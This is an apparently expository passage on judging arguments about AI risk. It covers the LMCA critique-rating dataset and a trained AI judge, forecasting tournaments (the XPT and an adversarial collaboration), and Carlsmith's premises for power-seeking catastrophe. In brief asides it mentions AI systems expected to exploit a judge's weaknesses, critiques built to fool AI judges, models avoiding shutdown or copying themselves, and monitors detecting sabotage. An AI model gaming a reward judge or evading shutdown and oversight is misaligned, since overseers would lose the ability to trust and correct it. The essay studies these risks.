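| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell exactly what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it has no bearing on the position |
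| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. Suppose someone thinks X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, so there is a 75% chance that at least one is true. If X were false, the 75% would fall to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The chance that X or Y is true then falls by one sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

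The rubric includes a warning to raters about critiques that refute something the position never claimed. For example, a critic may respond to the argument that a perfect memory makes AI potentially dangerous by describing an AI that remembers a great deal and is harmless. This refutes the claim that such an AI must be dangerous, so it has some strength, but its centrality is very low because the original claim was only that the AI could be dangerous. Appeals to authority, such as pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, earn no strength, whereas proxy scoring relies entirely on what other people think.

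The paper's version of the dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, Caspar Oesterheld 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

The paper compares two sets of ratings in two ways. One looks only at pairs of critiques of the same position. If a human gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 and a model ranks them in the opposite order, the model's error is 0.02, so mistakes about nearly equal critiques hardly count. The other is a weighted difference across the scales:

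0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute gap between the two ratings. If the human finds a critique too unclear, only the gaps in clarity and overall quality count.

### How far the raters agreed

To find out how much the ratings depend on the rater, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner each rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. The raters did not see each other's ratings at first. They then discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours in two meetings, and further in writing. Under the rules, they could change a rating only because of an argument, not merely because others disagreed.

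The table shows how far ratings were from the average final rating on the weighted difference, where 0 is perfect agreement.

| | Difference from the final average |
|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Discussion brought the raters closer together, but checking one's own work also had a large effect. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and her difference fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI models' ratings while rechecking, but they seemed to help little. Much of the early disagreement may therefore have been due to haste.

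The comparison with GPT-5 is slightly unfair, because each rater's own score is part of the average and the model's is not. If four raters make independent errors of the same size, an equally good outsider will be about 29% further from their average than they are. Such an outsider would differ from the average by no more than about 0.09, still well below GPT-5's 0.169. Oesterheld was also closer than GPT-5 to Cooper's ratings before any discussion. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated, Oesterheld differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5 differed from them by 0.208.

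Most large disagreements came from different readings of the text. Raters also differed over how much detail a critique needs to refute a position, and sometimes over whether an argument was right. One position in the dataset was a blog post by Oesterheld himself, and the raters debated what its main conclusion was. Large disagreements about correctness often arose because a rater had misjudged the proportion of true statements, and these were easy to settle.

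After the discussions, nearly all the large gaps had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Three disagreements remained large:

- In one case, raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
- Another concerned an appeal to intuition. The position held that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, since only interference by others can do so. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed them at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree to walk. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, and three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.
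- In the third, the position called for the state to mix ethnic groups in every neighbourhood, by relocating households if necessary. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether anyone who held the position would already have taken this into account, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

In another case, raters agreed closely on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. This is the test's best evidence that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion.

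### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the Conceptual Reasoning Index with Anthropic. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, ACCoRD 20% and a test called DTBench the other 20%. The index uses a larger release of LMCA, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. It tests AI models, and no human has a score on it.

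DTBench covers decisions in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. Epoch AI says DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 unscored questions about attitudes. Random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98%.

On the index as a whole, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score. Claude Opus 5 had the top score when the index appeared, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the real ceiling is about 91. ACCoRD and DTBench allow scores of around 100, but they expect even an ideal judge to reach only about 85 on LMCA because the human ratings are noisy, and

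0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The figure of 85 gives an estimate of how consistent the human ratings are. Epoch AI explains that in this release, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the human ones, multiplied by 100. If an ideal judge would have a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings, then by the usual statistical model about 72% of the variance in the human ratings (0.85²) reflects something stable and the other 28% is noise. Two equally noisy sets of ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with each other. Within this group, judgments of informal arguments are therefore much more than personal taste, though a single rating is only a rough guide.

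The stable part could reflect the raters' shared habits of thought as well as the quality of the critiques. A model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, so a score near the ceiling would show only that the model had matched the raters.

### Whether a few raters can set the standard

This leaves LMCA open to the objection that it is circular. Its raters work on similar questions, and several of them work together. If they overrate the kind of argument that is popular in their field, the dataset will record that preference as good judgment. The larger release does little to broaden the standard, because Cooper rated all but 16 of its critiques. The raters also wrote some of the critiques. The rating procedure hides who wrote each critique, but Cooper and colleagues say that the source is often obvious and that the long critiques they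 wrote are almost always strong.

They defend their approach by noting that philosophers have settled few big debates, but people on both sides often agree that the same arguments are important, which is why textbooks concentrate on arguments. They think the rating test supports the view that rating arguments makes judgments much less subjective, though not fully objective. They concede that other raters might have produced different results.

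The reply answers the charge that the ratings are one person's whims, but not the charge that the raters are alike, because everyone in the rating test belonged to the same small group. Cooper and colleagues found that clashes of intuition caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but a group with similar intuitions would be expected to find that. A better test, which the paper does not report, would give the 52 critiques to academic philosophers and to researchers who doubt that AI is dangerous. If they rated the critiques without any discussion and their ratings came as close to Cooper's as Oesterheld's did, the objection would be much weaker.

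Even perfect ratings of individual arguments would not determine how confident an expert should be in the conclusion, because the ratings don't measure how much the arguments overlap. Suppose ten critiques each refute 10% of the case for expecting an AI catastrophe. If they make independent points, about 35% of the original confidence should remain (0.9¹⁰), but if they all make the same point in different words, 90% should remain.

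The raters' preferences will matter more if developers train AI systems on them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 project that trained a mid-sized language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on ratings like Cooper's. The model gave each critique a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. On critiques not used in training, its rankings were about halfway between those of the untrained model and those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

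Most of the improvement came from learning to reject bad critiques, especially those written by AI models. In one test, among critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the machine-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. The trained model rated none of them that high. The untrained model may have given high ratings to fluent, confident writing even when the reasoning was poor. But the difference between machine-written and human-written critiques may be partly an artefact, because LMCA includes some machine-written critiques chosen for their ability to fool AI judges.

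The training gains persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the model had not just memorised phrases. Results on Chinese translations were mixed at first but improved with longer training in the one case the project tried. The ratings must therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn from a few hundred examples. That pattern could be real quality or a preference the raters share, because a model could learn either equally well.

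The project's next step would be to reward other AI systems for writing arguments that the trained judge rates highly. The researchers expect those systems to find many ways of exploiting the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better.

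## Whether measured skill carries over to AI safety questions

A direct test would check whether AI safety researchers who score well on reasoning tasks also give better answers to AI safety questions. A few hundred of them could complete cognitive tasks like those in the Forecasting Proficiency Test, then answer questions that resolve within a year or two. Some would be forecasts, such as whether an outside evaluator will catch a new model trying to avoid shutdown. Others would be about strategy, such as which of two monitoring methods will detect more sabotage in a laboratory's planned experiment.

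As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. It would not need to be enormous. To detect a correlation of r, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, it would need about

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

participants, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That is 194 people for a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of reasoning tests in forecasting tournaments, and 52 for a correlation of 0.38. Finding suitable questions would be harder than finding participants, because so many answers depend on the general pace of AI progress.

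*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison in AI models. Its results also vary by field. On multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%, GPT-5.4 was right about 82% of the time in both biology and AI research. Llama 3.3 was right 52% of the time in biology but only 33% in AI research. However, a model's training data may include many reasoning tests, so a gap between its reasoning and its forecasting is weak evidence of a similar gap in people.

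### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

Among studies of people, the XPT comes closest to a direct test, because the same participants forecast near-term events and the risk of extinction. Their accuracy on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. This result leaves open whether forecasting skill is useful for judging AI risk.

The correlation is between skill and belief, so it can be zero even when skilled forecasters are more accurate. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. Two skilled forecasters say 4% and 6%, and two unskilled ones say 1% and 9%. Both pairs average 5%, so the correlation is zero, but the skilled forecasters' errors are a quarter as large. Skill shows up in this example as closer agreement, but in real data closer agreement could also come from a shared mistake.

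A strong correlation would have been ambiguous too. Expecting little change helped forecasters on many of the near-term questions, and it also leads to low estimates of extinction risk. Accurate forecasters could therefore have given lower estimates without knowing anything special about AI.

Given this result, adopting the estimates of the most accurate participants would not settle the dispute, because the average would stay about the same.

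The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that XPT participants who were good at predicting each other's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so their advantage may not reflect any special insight into the future.

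People also tend to assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most superforecasters gave very low estimates, someone who thought the risk was 0.5% could predict their median well by assuming they agreed with her, while someone who thought it was 25% would have to imagine a very different view. This tendency alone would produce a correlation between low estimates and accurate predictions of other people's answers.

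People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This could reflect a general sense of how fragile civilisation is, in which case knowledge of AI would explain only part of the disagreement. But it could also be sound reasoning, since someone who expects powerful AI might think it will make the other dangers worse.

### Months of argument

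Few people changed their minds during the XPT, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster estimated 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the two groups mostly agreed where there were good historical data. They gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about unprecedented events, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. This suggests that both groups could use data competently but disagreed about how to forecast without it.

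The tournament's format may partly explain the failure to converge. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, complained that it spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the main points of disagreement. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

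The Forecasting Research Institute removed several of these obstacles in its follow-up study, which it called an adversarial collaboration. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants worked for eight weeks on AI alone and held discussions by video call as well as in writing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The question covered extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which humans survive under AI control.

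The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups gave similar chances that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But they expected very different things to follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

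The two groups' answers came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that humans often wiped out large, less intelligent mammals after arriving in new places. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future.

Researchers could study that last difference directly. The institute asks whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who do not. An answer would help more than another round of debate in deciding whose judgment to trust, although arguments about elections may fail for different reasons than arguments about AI.

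### Why near-term evidence moves the camps so little

Events might settle the dispute if discussion cannot, and Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence from them would have to be. As in the chip task, evidence multiplies a person's odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). Suppose an AI system does something alarming, and everyone agrees that this is ten times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% has odds of about 0.0012, which rise to 0.012, a probability of about 1.2%. The table also shows the effect of equally strong evidence in the other direction.

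| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| After 10-to-1 evidence of danger | 1.2% | 71% |
| After 10-to-1 evidence of safety | 0.012% | 2.4% |

Evidence of danger widens the gap between the two groups' estimates from about 20 percentage points to 70, even though both groups accept the evidence and reason correctly from it. A sceptic would need evidence favouring danger by about 208 to 1 to reach the worried group's original 20%. Two independent observations, each favouring danger by 10 to 1, would raise her estimate to only about 11%.

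Strong evidence also has to be surprising. An observation can be ten times as probable before a catastrophe only if it has at most a 10% chance of happening otherwise. If the sceptic thinks some alarming behaviour has a 20% chance of appearing in a world that stays safe, seeing it can multiply her odds of catastrophe by at most five. Many of the warning signs people expect within a few years are too likely to change a sceptic's mind much.

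It is also hard to find a question whose answer would bring the groups together. Suppose both give an event a 20% chance. A worried participant at 20% would rise to 40% if it happened and fall to 15% if it did not, while a sceptic at 0.12% would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. The average gap afterwards would be

0.2 × (40 − 0.4) + 0.8 × (15 − 0.05) = 19.88 points

which is exactly the gap they started with. People who update correctly cannot expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction, so if two camps agree on how likely an event is, neither can expect it to narrow the gap.

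The participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for the best such questions, which the institute calls cruxes. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Questions on familiar topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, made weaker cruxes.

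For both groups, another informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That may be sensible, because people whose reasoning they trust could be responding to new evidence. But people may also adopt the views of those around them, in which case agreement within a group adds little evidence.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for informative questions another way, by asking 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimates of extinction risk. They turned the answers from these interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. The researchers used these judgments to calculate each question's value on a scale where 100% means that its answer would be as informative as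 learning whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems take away assets, votes or other basic rights from many people in a country | 3.55% |
| Best popular question from forecasting platforms, about success in aligning very advanced AI | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, but still far from decisive. The most informative question of all is about a disaster, so waiting for its answer would be a poor way to decide whether to take precautions against one.

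The two groups also value different evidence. The experts learned most from questions about AI capabilities, alignment and concrete harms, while the superforecasters were less interested in alignment. A breakthrough in alignment research might therefore reassure the experts without affecting the superforecasters, who were not worried about alignment.

Neither project can separate a person's skill from her opinion of AI. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that every participant in the interviews and ratings for *Conditional Trees* was either a worried expert or a relatively sceptical superforecaster. In the adversarial collaboration, all eleven worried participants were experts and nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. A better design would recruit equal numbers of worried superforecasters and sceptical AI researchers to test whether people with the same skills agree.

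### Carlsmith's six premises

Another way to locate the disagreement is to break an argument into premises and ask people about each one. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column shows probabilities for someone who is about 35% lower than Carlsmith on every premise.

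| Premise | Carlsmith | About 35% lower |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level, at a feasible cost | 65% | 42% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 26% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 42% |
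| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 26% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 62% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.38% |

Carlsmith's figure is the product

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The second person's total happens to equal the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI in the XPT, although that question had a different outcome and deadline. Two people can differ thirteenfold overall without disagreeing sharply about any one premise. Such a gap is hard to resolve by debate because no single argument accounts for most of it.

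Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had superforecasters assess Carlsmith's premises and published reviews by 17 of them. Assessing the premises separately shows which steps they reject, which a single low estimate for the whole argument would not, and makes part of the argument testable. The first premise will become clearer as AI develops, and evaluators can look for power-seeking in experiments. A good record on those questions would still not show that someone can judge the fifth premise, which concerns how far a failure would spread once it began.

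Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the answer. Someone who knows nothing about the premises and gives each one a 50% chance will get 1.6% from six steps, but about 6% if the same argument is split into only four. A low result from a long list may therefore reflect the number of steps more than any belief about AI. People can also underestimate the probability of later steps by forgetting to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. For example, if AI has just done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, the chance that people lose control completely should be much higher than it seems today.

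### Superforecasters or AI specialists

One reason to trust superforecasters is their record. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Superforecasters also seem to avoid overreacting to dramatic news. In *Not So Fast* (2026), the company Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when financial markets swung towards expecting US interest rates to stop rising. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

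Good Judgment chose this example and has a commercial interest in it. The example also concerns a decision that the US central bank has made many times. A habit of discounting alarming news helps when most alarms are false, but it would be harmful if AI were about to change the world faster than earlier technologies did. McCluskey reports that sceptics in the XPT pointed to inventions such as the internet, which had less effect on economic growth than some people predicted. Those inventions are a reasonable starting point for an estimate, but they may be weak evidence about a technology that could replace its inventors.

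Selection effects give a second reason to prefer superforecasters. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long taken AI risk seriously. In the adversarial collaboration, the participants worried about AI came through referrals from the same movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The XPT's experts may also have been influenced by earlier estimates, because the background material on AI listed seven of them, and four were exactly 5%.

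These facts are a good reason not to treat the experts' median as the view of the whole field, but they do not show that the experts are wrong. People who conclude that a danger is serious are more likely to work on it, whether or not their reasoning is sound. Superforecasters also have their own community, and those who had paid little attention to AI before 2022 may have been sceptical because they had not examined the arguments.

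That is the main complaint of people who trust AI specialists more. McCluskey found that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. One thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, until McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Alexander was also unimpressed by the sceptics' objections, and doubted that newcomers could understand the problem after a few months of discussion shared with dozens of other questions.

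Specialists may also need less help from historical comparisons, because they can reason from how the systems work. A chess player will predict the winner of a game better than a superforecaster who has never studied chess. Specialists have less of an advantage in predicting elections, because there are many past elections to compare and most educated people understand roughly how they work. AI risk lies somewhere between these cases, because it involves technical questions about how training shapes a system's goals and political ones about whether governments would notice a danger and act in time.

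The experts' record on AI supports the specialists' case, at least for capabilities. They underestimated benchmark progress less than the superforecasters did, and Steinhardt ranked their forecasts higher for that reason. They also came closer on training costs. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. A leaked figure already put GPT-4 at $63 million in 2023.

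There are two problems with using this record to support the experts' estimates of extinction. First, McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, so the XPT may not have tested the specialists whom critics have in mind. Second, the superforecasters doubted extinction mainly for reasons other than timing. When the institute asked both groups to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, while the AI experts' rose to 6%, and better forecasts of capabilities cannot explain that remaining difference.

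*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. This suggests that technical knowledge is not enough to settle the question, though these people may still be more reliable than outsiders on the parts that depend on how models work.

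Before the tournament's results appeared, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He considered the participants well informed and the incentives reasonable, which gave him a strong reason to move towards their much lower figures. But he found their arguments weak, and he lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%. This is defensible if he can judge arguments about AI better than the participants could. But everyone in the dispute could claim to be the better judge, and the XPT's experts and superforecasters in effect did so about each other.

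Someone who trusts both sides still has to choose a way to combine their estimates, and the choice has large effects. Take the adversarial collaboration's final figures, 20% and 0.12%. Their simple average is about 10%. Averaging the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

or a probability of about 1.7%. The simple average makes sense if one camp has the right model of the world and the other does not, with an even chance of each. The geometric average is more appropriate if each camp has part of the evidence and its errors are as likely to be too high as too low, on a scale of ratios.

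Under the first approach, even a little trust in the worried group matters a great deal. Someone who gives the sceptics' model a 90% chance of being right would put the risk at

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

which is about 17 times the sceptics' own figure. She could think superforecasters are much better judges than AI specialists and still be unable to use their estimate as it stands. To stay below 0.2%, she would have to give the worried group's model less than a 0.5% chance of being right. Neither side's record on resolved questions comes close to justifying that much confidence.

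### AI forecasters

By 2026 AI systems had become a third candidate, because they could forecast resolvable questions about as well as skilled humans. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, and that an earlier model's forecasts had nearly copied the market prices it saw, with a correlation of 0.994. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, avoided the first problem by using current forecasters. Ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant, although four of the professionals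 individually beat every AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he calls them close. It is as uncertain for AI systems as for people whether this skill carries over to questions about AI risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, though that test was about a year earlier. The institute is studying causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes. They cannot do this for AI policy, and nobody has a record of AI systems' forecasts over 25 years. AI forecasters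 have also underestimated AI progress, as human ones have, so agreement between them on AI risk could be a shared mistake.
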